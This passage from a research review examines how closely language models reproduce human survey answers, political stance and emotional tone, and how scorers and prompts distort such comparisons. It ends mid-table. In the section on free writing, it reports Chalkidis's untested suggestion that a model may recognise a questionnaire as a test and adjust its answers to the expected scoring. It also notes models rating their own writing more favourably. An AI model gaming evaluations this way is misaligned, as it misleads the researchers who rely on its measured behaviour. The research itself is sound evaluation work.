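Among people, suburban residents are 0.30 from each of the other groups, and rural and city residents are 0.60 apart, so the median distance is 0.30. The model that answers 0, 50 and 100 has distances of 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00. Its differences are 1.67 times as large as those among people, which gives a score of 0.60. Its widest gap is between the same two groups as among people, which gives a score of 1.00. Its errors are 0.20, 0 and 0.20, so its accuracy is 0.87. The cube root of 0.87 × 0.60 × 1.00 is 0.80.

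The model with answers of 50, 20 and 80 has the right amount of variation, but its widest gap is between suburban and city residents. The correlation is −0.5, so its structure score is zero. This model is exactly as accurate as the model that gives every group the same answer, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

Da Silva and colleagues use a similar example, but without a model like the one in the last row. That model reverses rural and city residents, yet it gets the highest full score in the table. Distances between groups have no direction, so they stay the same when the groups are reversed. The mistake shows only in the accuracy of 0.60, which is well below the 0.80 for giving every group the same answer. Researchers should therefore report the three parts alongside the full score and check whether the groups' average answers are in the right order.

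### How models score

Da Silva and colleagues applied the measure to Boelaert and colleagues' four questions. They tested six open-weight models as released and after two kinds of further training, along with GPT-5.6 Terra and two sets of answers from Mixtral. For most models, they used both token probabilities and sampled answers, which produced 164 combinations of model version, question and method.

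Median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three parts in 159 combinations. With those medians, even a model with exactly the right amount of variation would score only 0.37 overall, whereas an ordinary average of the parts would be 0.63.

An accuracy of 0.83 is also lower than that of a baseline that ignores group traits and predicts the survey's overall average answer for every group, like the first model in the table. This baseline scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and matched or beat the model's accuracy in 157 of the 164 combinations.

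Of the 52 combinations with unmodified models, excluding Mixtral, 43 had smaller differences between groups than the survey and 9 had larger ones. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1, so a model that responds strongly to a persona may be exaggerating the wrong differences.

Chance differences in the survey probably account for part of the low structure scores. The groups average about 39 people, so on a yes-or-no question two groups with identical views would typically appear about nine points apart, and no model could predict such gaps. Resampling the respondents would show how high a score is realistic. Some of the differences were real, however, because Boelaert and colleagues' simple regression predicted the groups better than the language models did.

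The evidence covers five countries and four questions, all in English. GPT-5.6 Terra was the only proprietary model in the new tests, so the results don't establish how the strongest current models would score. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that silicon samples from GPT-5.4 diverged meaningfully from human samples with both a quick method and a slower one.

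A model can also reproduce a difference between groups but get the details behind it wrong. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight models with 843 Americans who rated affordable-housing projects two miles and an eighth of a mile from home. Among the respondents, moving the project closer lowered support by 0.285 points more for homeowners than for renters on a four-point scale. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest, at 0.242, and was the only model to pass the equivalence test that Cai and colleagues had set in advance.

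But Qwen understated the difference among Republicans and exaggerated it among independents. Within a typical group, its answers had about a tenth of the variance of people's answers. Changing which distance came first shifted the difference between owners and renters by 0.367, which is more than the human effect. Qwen may therefore have matched the main human result by luck.

### Training on survey answers

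Some researchers try to improve representation by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested a method called CultureLLM, which trains a model on World Values Survey questions, paraphrases of them, and one country's typical answers. They made German and Mexican versions of six models and tested them on the four questions, none of which appeared in the training data.

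Across all countries, German training raised the full score in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23, with an average change of −0.024. Mexican training raised it in 19 and lowered it in 23, with an average change of −0.014. Within Mexico, the Mexican versions came 0.038 closer to the country's average answers on a scale from 0 to 1, but the full score fell by 0.010.

In one much better result, the largest Gemma model's full score on happiness within Germany rose by 0.371 after German training, while its match with the German average barely changed. This gain is well above the variation between repeated runs, but it is one of many comparisons, and most other models and questions did not show a similar gain.

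The training data help explain the weak results, because the model learns from them what Germans answer overall but not how young Germans differ from old ones. With sampled answers, the median score for the amount of variation within the target country fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico. Training on the answers of separate subgroups seems more promising, but in a test on one small model, structure was still the weakest part.

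Fine-tuning can help models predict individuals' attitudes without helping them reproduce the distribution of attitudes within groups. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on interviews and survey records. The trained models predicted whether a person's attitude was positive, neutral or negative with 55 to 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 to 45 per cent when the same models were instead given a few examples in the prompt. But the average Wasserstein distance from groups' real attitudes was almost the same for both approaches, at 0.38 and 0.37.

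### Correlations between questions

A model can also reproduce the group differences on each question but misrepresent how answers to different questions are related. Suppose half the population supports both a carbon tax and a meat tax, and the other half opposes both. A model that answers the two questions independently, with 50 per cent support for each, matches the population's support for each tax. But only a quarter of its simulated people support both taxes, and half support exactly one, which nobody in the population does.

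Williams and colleagues tested such connections with 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They compared persona prompts for the small model Phi-3 Mini with OpinionGPT, a set of fine-tuned versions of the same model. OpinionGPT's developers trained each version on posts from a Reddit forum for one group, such as r/AskAGerman.

For eight of the ten groups, OpinionGPT matched people's answers to single questions more closely than the persona prompts did. Persona prompts often reduced a group's answers to a single option, while OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than people's did.

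The researchers then calculated how strongly each pair of questions correlated across the ten groups' average answers, leaving out 18 questions whose options had no order. They correlated the models' results with people's, which gave 0.158 for persona prompts and 0.090 for OpinionGPT. Two random halves of the survey scored 0.999 against each other, and shuffled survey answers scored about zero. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompts rose to 0.240 and OpinionGPT fell to −0.018. Persona prompts did slightly better, but both methods lost most of the pattern. For correlations between individual questions, OpinionGPT had a slightly smaller average error size, at 0.638 against 0.679 for persona prompts.

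These results come from one small model, and each correlation uses only ten points, so a mistake about one or two groups can change that correlation considerably. The groups also overlap, since a German woman belongs to at least two of them. Most importantly, the method tests only whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, not whether the same people hold both opinions, as in the tax example. Testing that would require a simulated respondent to answer the whole questionnaire with its earlier answers in context.

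Argyle and colleagues ran a similar test, giving GPT-3 a person's real answers to 11 survey questions and having it predict the twelfth. They measured the association between pairs of questions with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and GPT-3's associations differed from people's by an average of only −0.026. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average, but GPT-3 also largely reproduced which associations were strong and which were weak. The task was easier than Williams and colleagues' because 11 real answers reveal far more about a person than the word "German" does. Simulated answers are therefore probably more trustworthy for filling gaps in a survey that people have mostly completed than for replacing the survey.

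## Comparing the stance and tone of free writing

Most of the comparisons so far gave the model a list of answers to choose from. Users more often ask an assistant to write something, such as an essay, a letter or a post, and the answer it chooses from a list may not reliably predict what it will write. Any comparison of valence also requires free writing.

### Why survey answers may not predict writing

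Röttger and colleagues started from earlier findings that models often take one stance on a multiple-choice question and another in an open reply. In a spot check that Didenko and colleagues mention, five of GPT-4's six free answers were balanced. A model may also detect that a questionnaire is a test. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) suggests that the model may then adjust its answers to the expected scoring, but does not test whether this happens.

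A model that won't state an opinion can still write one-sided texts. In *MillStone* (2025), a test of nine models on controversial issues, Claude Opus 4 often refused when a neutral prompt asked it to take a stance. Researchers later gave a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary writing requests about 107 Swedish policy proposals. For 21 of the proposals, most of its texts presented only the case in favour. An auditor who asks only direct questions could miss texts like these.

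Studies disagree about the direction of the difference, so there is no standard correction for it. GPT-4's balanced answers suggest that models are less opinionated in free writing, but Didenko and colleagues also cite a study in which models' cultural leanings grew stronger when they could answer freely.

Free writing is still sensitive to wording. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, questioned ten models about ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using both five-point scales and open questions. In one experiment they changed only the politically loaded terms, for instance from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". In another they built a political claim into the question, such as the claim that immigration strains public services. On average, the models' stance moved 0.74 points towards the side the wording suggested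 when the terms changed, and 1.14 points when a claim was built in. Changing the terms alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of cases for open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. The built-in claims had a particularly strong effect on free text, though some of that effect may come from the model discussing the claim it was given.

### From human texts to a comparison

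To compare free writing, researchers collect human texts, write prompts to match them, sample many outputs, score both sets the same way, and compare the scores. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) followed this procedure for news, using 13,371 *New York Times* articles from October 2023 to January 2024. All six models in the study were released before the articles were published, so none could have memorised them.

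The prompt should specify the genre, topic and length without suggesting a tone. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues gave each model an article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, and let it write up to 200 tokens. This method suits base models, but the comparison is imperfect. The journalist knew the whole story, so some of the difference in tone may come from facts the model lacked. Paying people to write openings from the headlines alone would have been fairer, but the researchers judged it too expensive.

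The number of outputs matters most for rare kinds of text. If one human text in a hundred is furious, a model that matches people perfectly has a 37 per cent chance of producing no furious text in 100 outputs. With 300 outputs, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

A scorer that works equally well on human and machine writing then rates both sets. The last step is to compare the mean, the spread and the tails (the shares of texts at the extremes). In this invented example, a scorer rated texts about mask rules from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and the middle columns give percentages.

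| Writer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| Cheerful model | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| Bland model | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Model that never rages | 0 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.94 |

The bland model has exactly the same mean as people, although it never produces text that expresses strong feeling. The mean for the model that never produces very angry text differs from people's by only 0.1, but the model leaves out the angriest tenth of what people write. A study that reported only means would find a problem with the cheerful model but probably miss the problems with the other two.

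Researchers should also compare texts on the same subject before pooling across subjects. Suppose human reviews of every book are half positive and half negative, while a model's reviews are always positive for half the books and always negative for the other half. The pooled scores would be identical, but the model's reviews of any given book would show none of the disagreement found among human reviewers.

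### Stance in IssueBench

Stance is easier to score than valence because readers tend to agree about it. Two researchers who labelled 500 texts for *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues' test of writing requests, disagreed on only 14.

Röttger and colleagues filtered 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots down to 32,100 about political issues. They grouped these by subject with a clustering program and drew 212 issues from the groups. Annotators then turned real writing requests into 3,916 templates by replacing the subject with a blank, keeping users' misspellings such as "poeem". Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. The experiments combined 1,000 of the templates with all three versions of each issue, which gave 636,000 requests.

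The stance scale runs from 1, for a text that gives only the case in favour, to 5, for a text that gives only the case against. Texts scored 2 or 4 mostly take one side but briefly mention the other, 3 means neutral or balanced, and refusals have their own category. Llama 3.1 70B scored the texts. On the 500 hand-labelled texts, it reached a macro F1 of 0.77, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight and has a maximum of 1. In most of its errors, it confused "only" with "mostly", and merging those categories raised the macro F1 to 0.88. On another 900 texts, drawn from the final results, it reached 0.78.

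Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a clear default stance on an issue if at least half its texts from the neutral requests fall in one category. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these, in favour on 67 and against on 44. The issues it opposed most consistently included domestic violence and racism. Those it favoured most consistently included gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree. Each of the ten models had a clear stance on more than 70 per cent of issues. This count may understate their consistency, because a model that splits most of its texts between "only in favour" and "mostly in favour" can miss the threshold even if none of its texts argue against the issue.

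A model's default stance also affects users who say which side they want. GPT-4o-mini usually took the requested side on 167 issues when asked to argue in favour and on 197 when asked to argue against. But on about 80 issues in each direction, most of its texts mentioned the other side unprompted. Across all the models, the more often a model wrote one-sided praise of something by default, the less often it wrote one-sided criticism of it on request (a correlation of −0.58).

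### Comparison with American voters

*IssueBench* contains no human texts, so on its own it can't show whether a model's stance is unusual. For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues found matching yes-or-no questions on iSideWith, a website where visitors vote on political issues. They scored both the votes and the models' texts by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a group that splits 70 to 30 in favour scores 0.40.

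The models were on average 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 away from Republican voters, and they were closer to Republicans on at most three issues. On same-sex marriage, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.95, while Republicans scored −0.24. But the models sometimes differed from Democrats too. On the death penalty, they scored about −0.5, while Democrats were almost evenly divided at −0.04. On eight issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party.

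iSideWith's visitors choose to take part, so they may not represent their parties. The score also treats a neutral text as if it were half a vote for each side, although voters had no neutral option. A model that wrote nothing but balanced essays would score 0 on every issue and would seem closest to whichever party was more divided. That could distort the result on some issues, but it can't explain a score of 0.9 on same-sex marriage. The firmer limit is the choice of issues: 20 that happened to match a website's questions are not a sample of American politics.

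### Later runs

Most of these models date from 2024, but Röttger and colleagues added DeepSeek-v3 and Grok-3-mini in July 2025 and found much the same pattern, with clear stances on 159 and 174 issues respectively. Even the two least similar models had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.03, which corresponds to a distance (the square root) of at most 0.17. The largest differences concerned China. Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions there, while the other models were critical. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger have since built 36,000 requests in English and Chinese on 60 American and Chinese issues to help researchers separate the effect of the language from that of the developer's country.

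By 2026 the models had become easier to tell apart. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) translated 77 *IssueBench* templates into Swedish and combined them with 107 policy proposals before that year's Swedish election. The table shows the number of proposals for which at least half of a model's texts fell into one category.

| Model | Only in favour | Mostly in favour | Neutral |
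|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 |

No model mostly argued against any of the proposals. The wording probably explains part of this. Röttger and colleagues state an issue neutrally as a noun phrase, such as "the legalization of marijuana". Bruinsma and colleagues instead used statements of what should happen, and their example of a neutral request asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A writer who argues for the euro is only following instructions. *MillStone* likewise found that every model it tested in full leaned towards the "pro" side of issues as worded.

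Responses to two proposals about gender suggest that the models were following the direction of each request. Apart from Grok, the models leaned in favour of both introducing a third legal gender (an average of 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (0.79). People who support one of these proposals tend to oppose the other.

Chalkidis tested the effect of templates using requests for writing, information and opinions on six political topics. One set of requests came from templates, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other after seeing examples of real users' messages. Human judges found Claude's requests about as realistic as genuine ones, and the templated requests clearly less realistic. The two sets produced different stance estimates for the same model. The difference was largest when the request was meant to be neutral, where templates exaggerated the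 model's leaning towards whatever the inserted phrase suggested. One safeguard is to phrase each proposal in both directions, such as adopting the euro and keeping the krona, and average the results.

Differences between models are more trustworthy because every model received the same wording. Grok was more conservative than the others on both a third legal gender (−0.46) and repealing the act (1.92), two proposals with opposite political leanings. It also favoured deporting immigrants for minor offences and banning burqas in public more than the other models did. GPT Chat Latest stood out for its neutrality. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned these scores, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its scoring against human readers.

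Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were nominally closest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The scale makes such a result likely because each party's position is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no zero, so a model that always wrote balanced texts would average between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the measured distances fall in that range, and a party with milder positions will tend to look closer.

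### Emotion in tweets

He and colleagues compared the emotions in tweets written by 36 models with those in tweets from Twitter users on two subjects, COVID-19 and abortion. They classified users as liberal or conservative by the news outlets those users linked to, which leaves out people who never share news. They had every model write 2,000 tweets on each topic within a subject, such as mask mandates, using ten different prompts. A classifier scored all the tweets for 11 emotions, including joy, optimism, anger and disgust.

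The affective alignment of a model with a group is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between their emotions, averaged over topics. That distance would normally treat joy and love as no more alike than joy and anger. He and colleagues therefore weighted emotions by their positions on Plutchik's wheel, a diagram that places similar emotions side by side. If the angle between two emotions is θ, in radians, their similarity is

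1 − θ/π

Opposite emotions have a similarity of 0, and emotions 45 degrees apart have 0.75. Like Wasserstein distance between the options on a survey scale, the weighting accounts for how far apart the emotions are.

He and colleagues used the distance between liberals and conservatives as a benchmark, and nearly all the models were further from both groups than the groups were from each other. This is a strict standard, because liberals and conservatives were writing for the same platform about the same events, often in reply to one another. A model that writes tweets in the formal style of a press release would fail to meet it whatever its politics. Measuring the distance between tweets and newspaper columns by writers of the same party would be a useful second benchmark, since it would show how much difference genre alone can make.

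All the models were closer to liberals on COVID-19. On abortion, some were slightly closer to liberals and others to conservatives, but the differences were not statistically significant. The result on one topic therefore did not generalize to the other. He and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because liberals dominated online discussion of COVID-19, while people had argued about abortion for decades in many other places.

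With persona prompts, mood matters more than party. On mask rules, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 assistant wrote with much less anger and disgust than people did, and with much more optimism. Asking for a conservative tweet made the models' writing more negative and gave it a wider range of emotions. This brought it closer to conservatives' writing, but also to liberals', which was also angrier than the models' writing. On COVID-19, eight of the 12 assistants matched the group they were imitating better than they had by default. The assistants remained closer to liberals even when imitating conservatives, and nearly all still differed from human writers by more than the two parties differed from each other.

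### Book reviews and narrowing

He and colleagues noticed that the models' emotions were more concentrated than people's as well as more positive. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, made this concentration their subject. They say that a model's output has narrowed if

D(h(x) | x ∼ P_gen) < D(h(x) | x ∼ P_src)

Here *h* extracts one property from a text *x*, such as its sentiment or topic, and *D* measures how much that property varies. P_gen is the distribution of texts the model generates, and P_src is the distribution of human texts it was trained on. Wu and colleagues approximated P_src with texts that were probably in the models' training data.

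To measure valence, they took 742 books with ten reviews each from Goodreads and had five models review the same books up to ten times each. A classifier labelled each review positive (1) or negative (0), and they averaged the labels for each book. The averages for people's reviews ranged from 0 to 1, while most of Llama 2 Chat's were above 0.85. Since each average covers at most ten reviews, one above 0.95 means that every review was positive. The table shows how often that happened.

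| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, trained from Llama 2 on example replies | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model was close to people and the assistants were not, which suggests that the cheerfulness comes from post-training.

This measure makes a moderate difference look much larger. If every review has the same chance *p* of being positive, all ten reviews of a book are positive with probability p¹⁰. This is 2.8 per cent when *p* is 0.70 and 82 per cent when *p* is 0.98, so a rise from 70 to 98 per cent positive reviews could produce the contrast between Goodreads users and Llama 2 Chat. Books vary in quality, so the real averages are somewhat lower, but the measure still exaggerates the difference. GPT-4's result needs no such adjustment, because it apparently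 never wrote a negative review.

Narrowing and a shifted mean are hard to separate with only two labels. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no score is

√[p(1 − p)]

which falls from 0.46 to 0.14 as *p* rises from 0.70 to 0.98. Any model that becomes this positive must also become less varied. A finer scale would help, since it could show whether a model's praise ranges from lukewarm to ecstatic as people's does.

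Properties that don't range from good to bad, such as topic, give better evidence of narrowing. Wu and colleagues sorted the reviews into about 2,000 topics and found that a model's reviews of one book covered fewer topics than people's did. Topics involving words such as "rob" and "kill" were especially scarce, so the loss of variety is partly linked to the cheerful tone. In a second experiment, on programming problems, GPT-4's correct solutions used a narrower range of algorithms than people's. The models' code was also more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human solution. Narrowing is welcome when it removes mistakes, but leaving out negative reviews doesn't do that.

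Changing the prompt or the sampling settings helped only a little. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as one of ten named people lowered the share of books it praised uniformly from 82.1 to 58.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed above 97 per cent. Raising the temperature made the text less coherent, and at 1.5, with no limit on unlikely words, only about half of Llama 2 Chat's reviews were coherent enough to use.

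### News, replies and simulated posts

Whether a model sounds more positive than people also depends on the genre and the task. The early models in *BOLD* portrayed actors unfavourably far more often than Wikipedia did. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found the opposite in news, where journalists' paragraphs expressed more fear and disgust, and less joy, than those of the six base models. Yet the larger models in that study wrote more toxic text than the smaller ones. A model's text can be more joyful on average and still contain more abuse in extreme cases, which is a good reason to measure average emotion and toxicity separately.

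*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on about 23,000 posts on climate change from Twitter and Reddit. The models replied to each post and, in a separate task, continued it as if they were its author. In most cases the models' texts were less emotional than the posts, and the replies were more neutral than the continuations. When Google's Gemma replied to emotional Reddit posts, more than half of its replies were neutral, whichever emotion the post expressed. But its continuations of angry posts were also angry in 34 per cent of cases, and many of its continuations of posts expressing other emotions were angry too. A researcher could therefore judge Gemma to be calming or inflammatory depending on which task they tested.

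However, Xu and colleagues had no human control, because they compared a model's reply with the post it answered, not with people's replies to the same post. People may also calm down when they answer someone, particularly if they disagree politely. The continuations have a similar problem. Only 1 per cent of Gemma's continuations of posts that expressed surprise did so themselves, but a person's second paragraph may not sound surprised either. Human replies and later posts by the same people would show how much of the change is peculiar to models.

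The widest gap in valence comes from posts about disability. In *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2025) collected 1,250 Reddit posts in which people mentioned their own disability or illness. They then asked three models to imagine being a person with a condition such as blindness, autism or depression, and to write a post introducing themselves and sharing, for example, the day's emotions. A word-list scorer rated 53 per cent of the real posts as negative, but rated 96.4 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's posts and 99.7 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's as positive.

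The request accounts for some of this, because people introducing themselves to strangers usually try to sound pleasant, whereas many people post in a disability forum because something has gone wrong. Bombieri and colleagues also drew about a sixth of the real posts from a forum on depression. A fairer test would compare the models' introductions with real ones, or ask the models for the kinds of posts people write on these forums.

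The results for depression are harder to attribute to the request. A second classifier found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47 per cent of the real posts, including some from every forum. When each model wrote 60 posts as a person with depression, the classifier found signs of moderate depression in 15 of Gemini's and none of GPT-4o-mini's, even though some prompts asked specifically about the writer's emotions that day.

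## What a difference in valence shows about bias, and what it does not

Bombieri and colleagues found an unusually wide gap in valence between real and model-written posts about disability. This gap shows only that the model's outputs, under the prompts used, differ in measured tone from the Reddit posts sampled. Broader conclusions, such as that the model is more cheerful than people or that it favours one group over another, each need their own evidence.

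The prompts matter because users often see only part of them. The "Explain this post" feature on the social network X sends a post to the model Grok along with X's instructions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, reproduced the feature for 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and had another model classify the stance of Grok's 1,170 claims. The claims supported the anti-abortion posts more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed X's guidelines one at a time. When they removed the one that recommends "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference was no longer statistically significant. The difference depended on X's wording, so it would be misleading to call it Grok's bias.

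### Errors in the scorer

The tool used to score valence can create a gap between human and model text, or change the gap's size, even when the texts stay the same. In *Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment*, Ha and O'Donoghue (2024) scored answers from people and ChatGPT to the same questions with VADER and TextBlob, two widely used tools that both use a scale from −1 to 1. Each cell below gives the average score for people, then for ChatGPT.

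| Subject | Words per answer | VADER | TextBlob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 82, 196 | 0.34, 0.08 | 0.14, 0.12 |
| Finance | 176, 233 | 0.46, 0.74 | 0.10, 0.12 |
| General questions | 31, 356 | 0.11, 0.38 | 0.05, 0.09 |
| Computer science | 193, 183 | 0.49, 0.67 | 0.05, 0.07 |

On these averages, every gap runs in the same direction with both tools, but the gaps are much larger with VADER. VADER's range from about a third to just over half of a standard deviation, while TextBlob's largest is about an eighth. Ha and O'Donoghue describe the overall agreement between the tools as low. Their significance tests are less helpful than the averages because the paper gives an identical test statistic for three of the four subjects, which looks like a copying error.

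The length of the answers probably explains part of the disagreement. TextBlob averages the scores of the words it recognises, whereas VADER adds them up to a total *s* and converts it to

s / √(s² + 15)

An answer whose word ratings add up to 1 gets a VADER score of 0.25, while one ten times as long with the same mix of words gets 0.93. ChatGPT's answers to general questions were more than eleven times as long as people's, so they could have scored as more positive even if the wording was equally cheerful. Length can't explain the whole difference, though, because ChatGPT's and people's computer science answers were about equally long and their scores still differed by 0.18.

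Many researchers now use a language model to score text, so their results depend on how they phrase the scoring question. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models judge 213 news headlines. On a six-point scale, 39.9 per cent of the judgments fell on the positive side. When the models had to choose between positive and negative, labelled neutrally as K and L, only 24.6 per cent were positive. When the question was whether the headline was negative, the share rose to 59.3 per cent because the models tended to answer "No", which counted as positive. Compared with human ratings of the same headlines, the scale ratings showed no consistent bias, while the choices between K and L leaned negative.

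A researcher might take human texts from an old dataset in which people rated tone on a scale, then score the model's texts with a two-option question. Based on Lu and colleagues' figures, the model's texts could then appear about 15 points more negative than the human texts even if their tone did not differ.

Using the same scorer and question for both sets prevents that mistake, but it doesn't help if the scorer makes different errors on human and machine writing. In the following example, half the texts in each set are truly positive.

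| | Model's texts | People's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 50% | 50% |
| Positive texts that the scorer flags as positive | 90% | 80% |
| Other texts that the scorer flags as positive | 20% | 10% |
| Share that the scorer reports as positive | 55% | 45% |
| Texts that the scorer classifies correctly | 85% | 85% |

The scorer produces a false ten-point gap. With 1,000 texts in each set, the margin of error would be 4.4 points, so the gap would be statistically significant.

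The correction follows from how the reported share arises. Let θ be the true share of positive texts, *t* the true-positive rate (90 per cent for the model's texts) and *f* the false-positive rate (20 per cent). The reported share is

p = tθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

For the model's texts this is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50, and for people's texts it is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50, so the gap disappears. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that judge texts.

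To find *t* and *f*, people have to label texts by hand, and they should label a sample from each source. If the two sources share the same rates, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by *t* − *f*, so the scorer's errors can shrink a real difference but can't create one. If the rates differ and the researcher applies one pair to both sets, the correction can increase the error. In the example, using the model's rates for both sets widens the false gap from 10 points to 14.

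Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data, where language models marked two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one of the judges had a t − f of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A comparison using shared rates in that subject confidently identified the wrong model as more accurate. Fiedler suggests checking whether t − f is similar for both sources before sharing rates, but warns that this check is not sufficient. The two sets in the table would pass it, since t − f is 0.70 for both, so researchers need to compare *t* and *f* separately.

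Checking overall accuracy does not guard against this either, because the scorer in the example is 85 per cent accurate on both sets. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that errors in one direction are easy to miss when researchers report only accuracy or F1. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) tested many combinations of model and prompt and found no significant correlation between F1 and the size of the bias. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so agreement from a second model is weak evidence that the first one's scores are right.

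A scorer probably makes different errors on human text than on model text. It may miss the sarcasm in a person's tweet, or count a chatbot's polite opening as joy. Language models can also rate their own writing more favorably. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), models scored their own feedback higher than human experts did, and scored teaching assistants' feedback lower. Those scores measure quality, so they don't prove that valence scores have the same bias, but they make it risky to assume that they don't.

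Correcting for these errors makes the estimate less precise. If people label m₁ positive texts and m₀ other texts from a source, and the scorer rates *n* texts, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

In the example, each source has 1,000 scored texts and 200 hand-labelled ones (100 positive and 100 other), which gives the corrected gap a margin of error of about 12 points. Reducing that to five points would take roughly 930 hand-labelled texts per source, even with 10,000 scored ones. Because the correction divides by t − f, a poor scorer greatly magnifies any error in the reported share. If t − f is 0.09, the error becomes eleven times as large.

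When the measure is an average score rather than the share of positive texts, the simplest correction is to add the average of the human rating minus the scorer's rating. If the scorer gives the model's texts an average of +0.30, and annotators rate a random sample of them 0.10 lower on average than the scorer does, the corrected average is +0.20. Human-written texts need a separate adjustment. Fiedler found that a refined version of this method worked better than the formula above when the scorer was poor.

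All these corrections adjust the scorer to match the annotators' judgements. If the annotators don't recognise the humour of an online forum, the corrected figures will reflect their misreadings.

### Genre, length and content

Even perfect scoring would not show whether a gap in valence comes from the writer or the writing task. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, studied grammar and word choice, but their design would also work for valence. They compared texts from seven open-weight models with human texts in five genres. They built a prompt from the details of each human text, such as its summary or title, and cut all the texts to about 400 tokens. They also measured the distance between random samples of human texts, which shows how large a gap chance alone would produce.

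Every model's text differed more from the human samples than those samples differed from each other. The closest model varied by genre: Qwen models were the most human-like in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B was in academic writing and how-to articles. If valence behaves similarly, a valence gap between model and human tweets is weak evidence about letters or essays. Matching the genre also doesn't change who wrote the human text, so a comparison with tweets still reflects the mood of people who choose to post.

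A matched prompt leaves the model to decide what happens in the text, and an invented story about a flood may end more happily than a real report of one. Researchers can control the content by giving the model human texts to rewrite. The original scores *x*, the rewritten version scores *y*, and the change is

β = y − x

Each text is its own control because both versions start from the same subject, facts and opinion. If the researcher also limits the length, most of the differences that complicate other comparisons disappear.

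Tsirtsis and colleagues used this method to study stance. They had nine models from five families rewrite human texts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve posts from Twitter and to turn sentences from the web into posts, in both cases keeping the author's voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using classifiers that were right for 87 per cent of the tweets and 90 per cent of the sentences.

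The edits consistently pushed opinions in particular directions, such as towards gun control. The main analysis left out posts that changed sides when rewritten, but how often this happened is informative. The table gives the rates for the tweets and two of the models.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
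|---|---|---|---|---|
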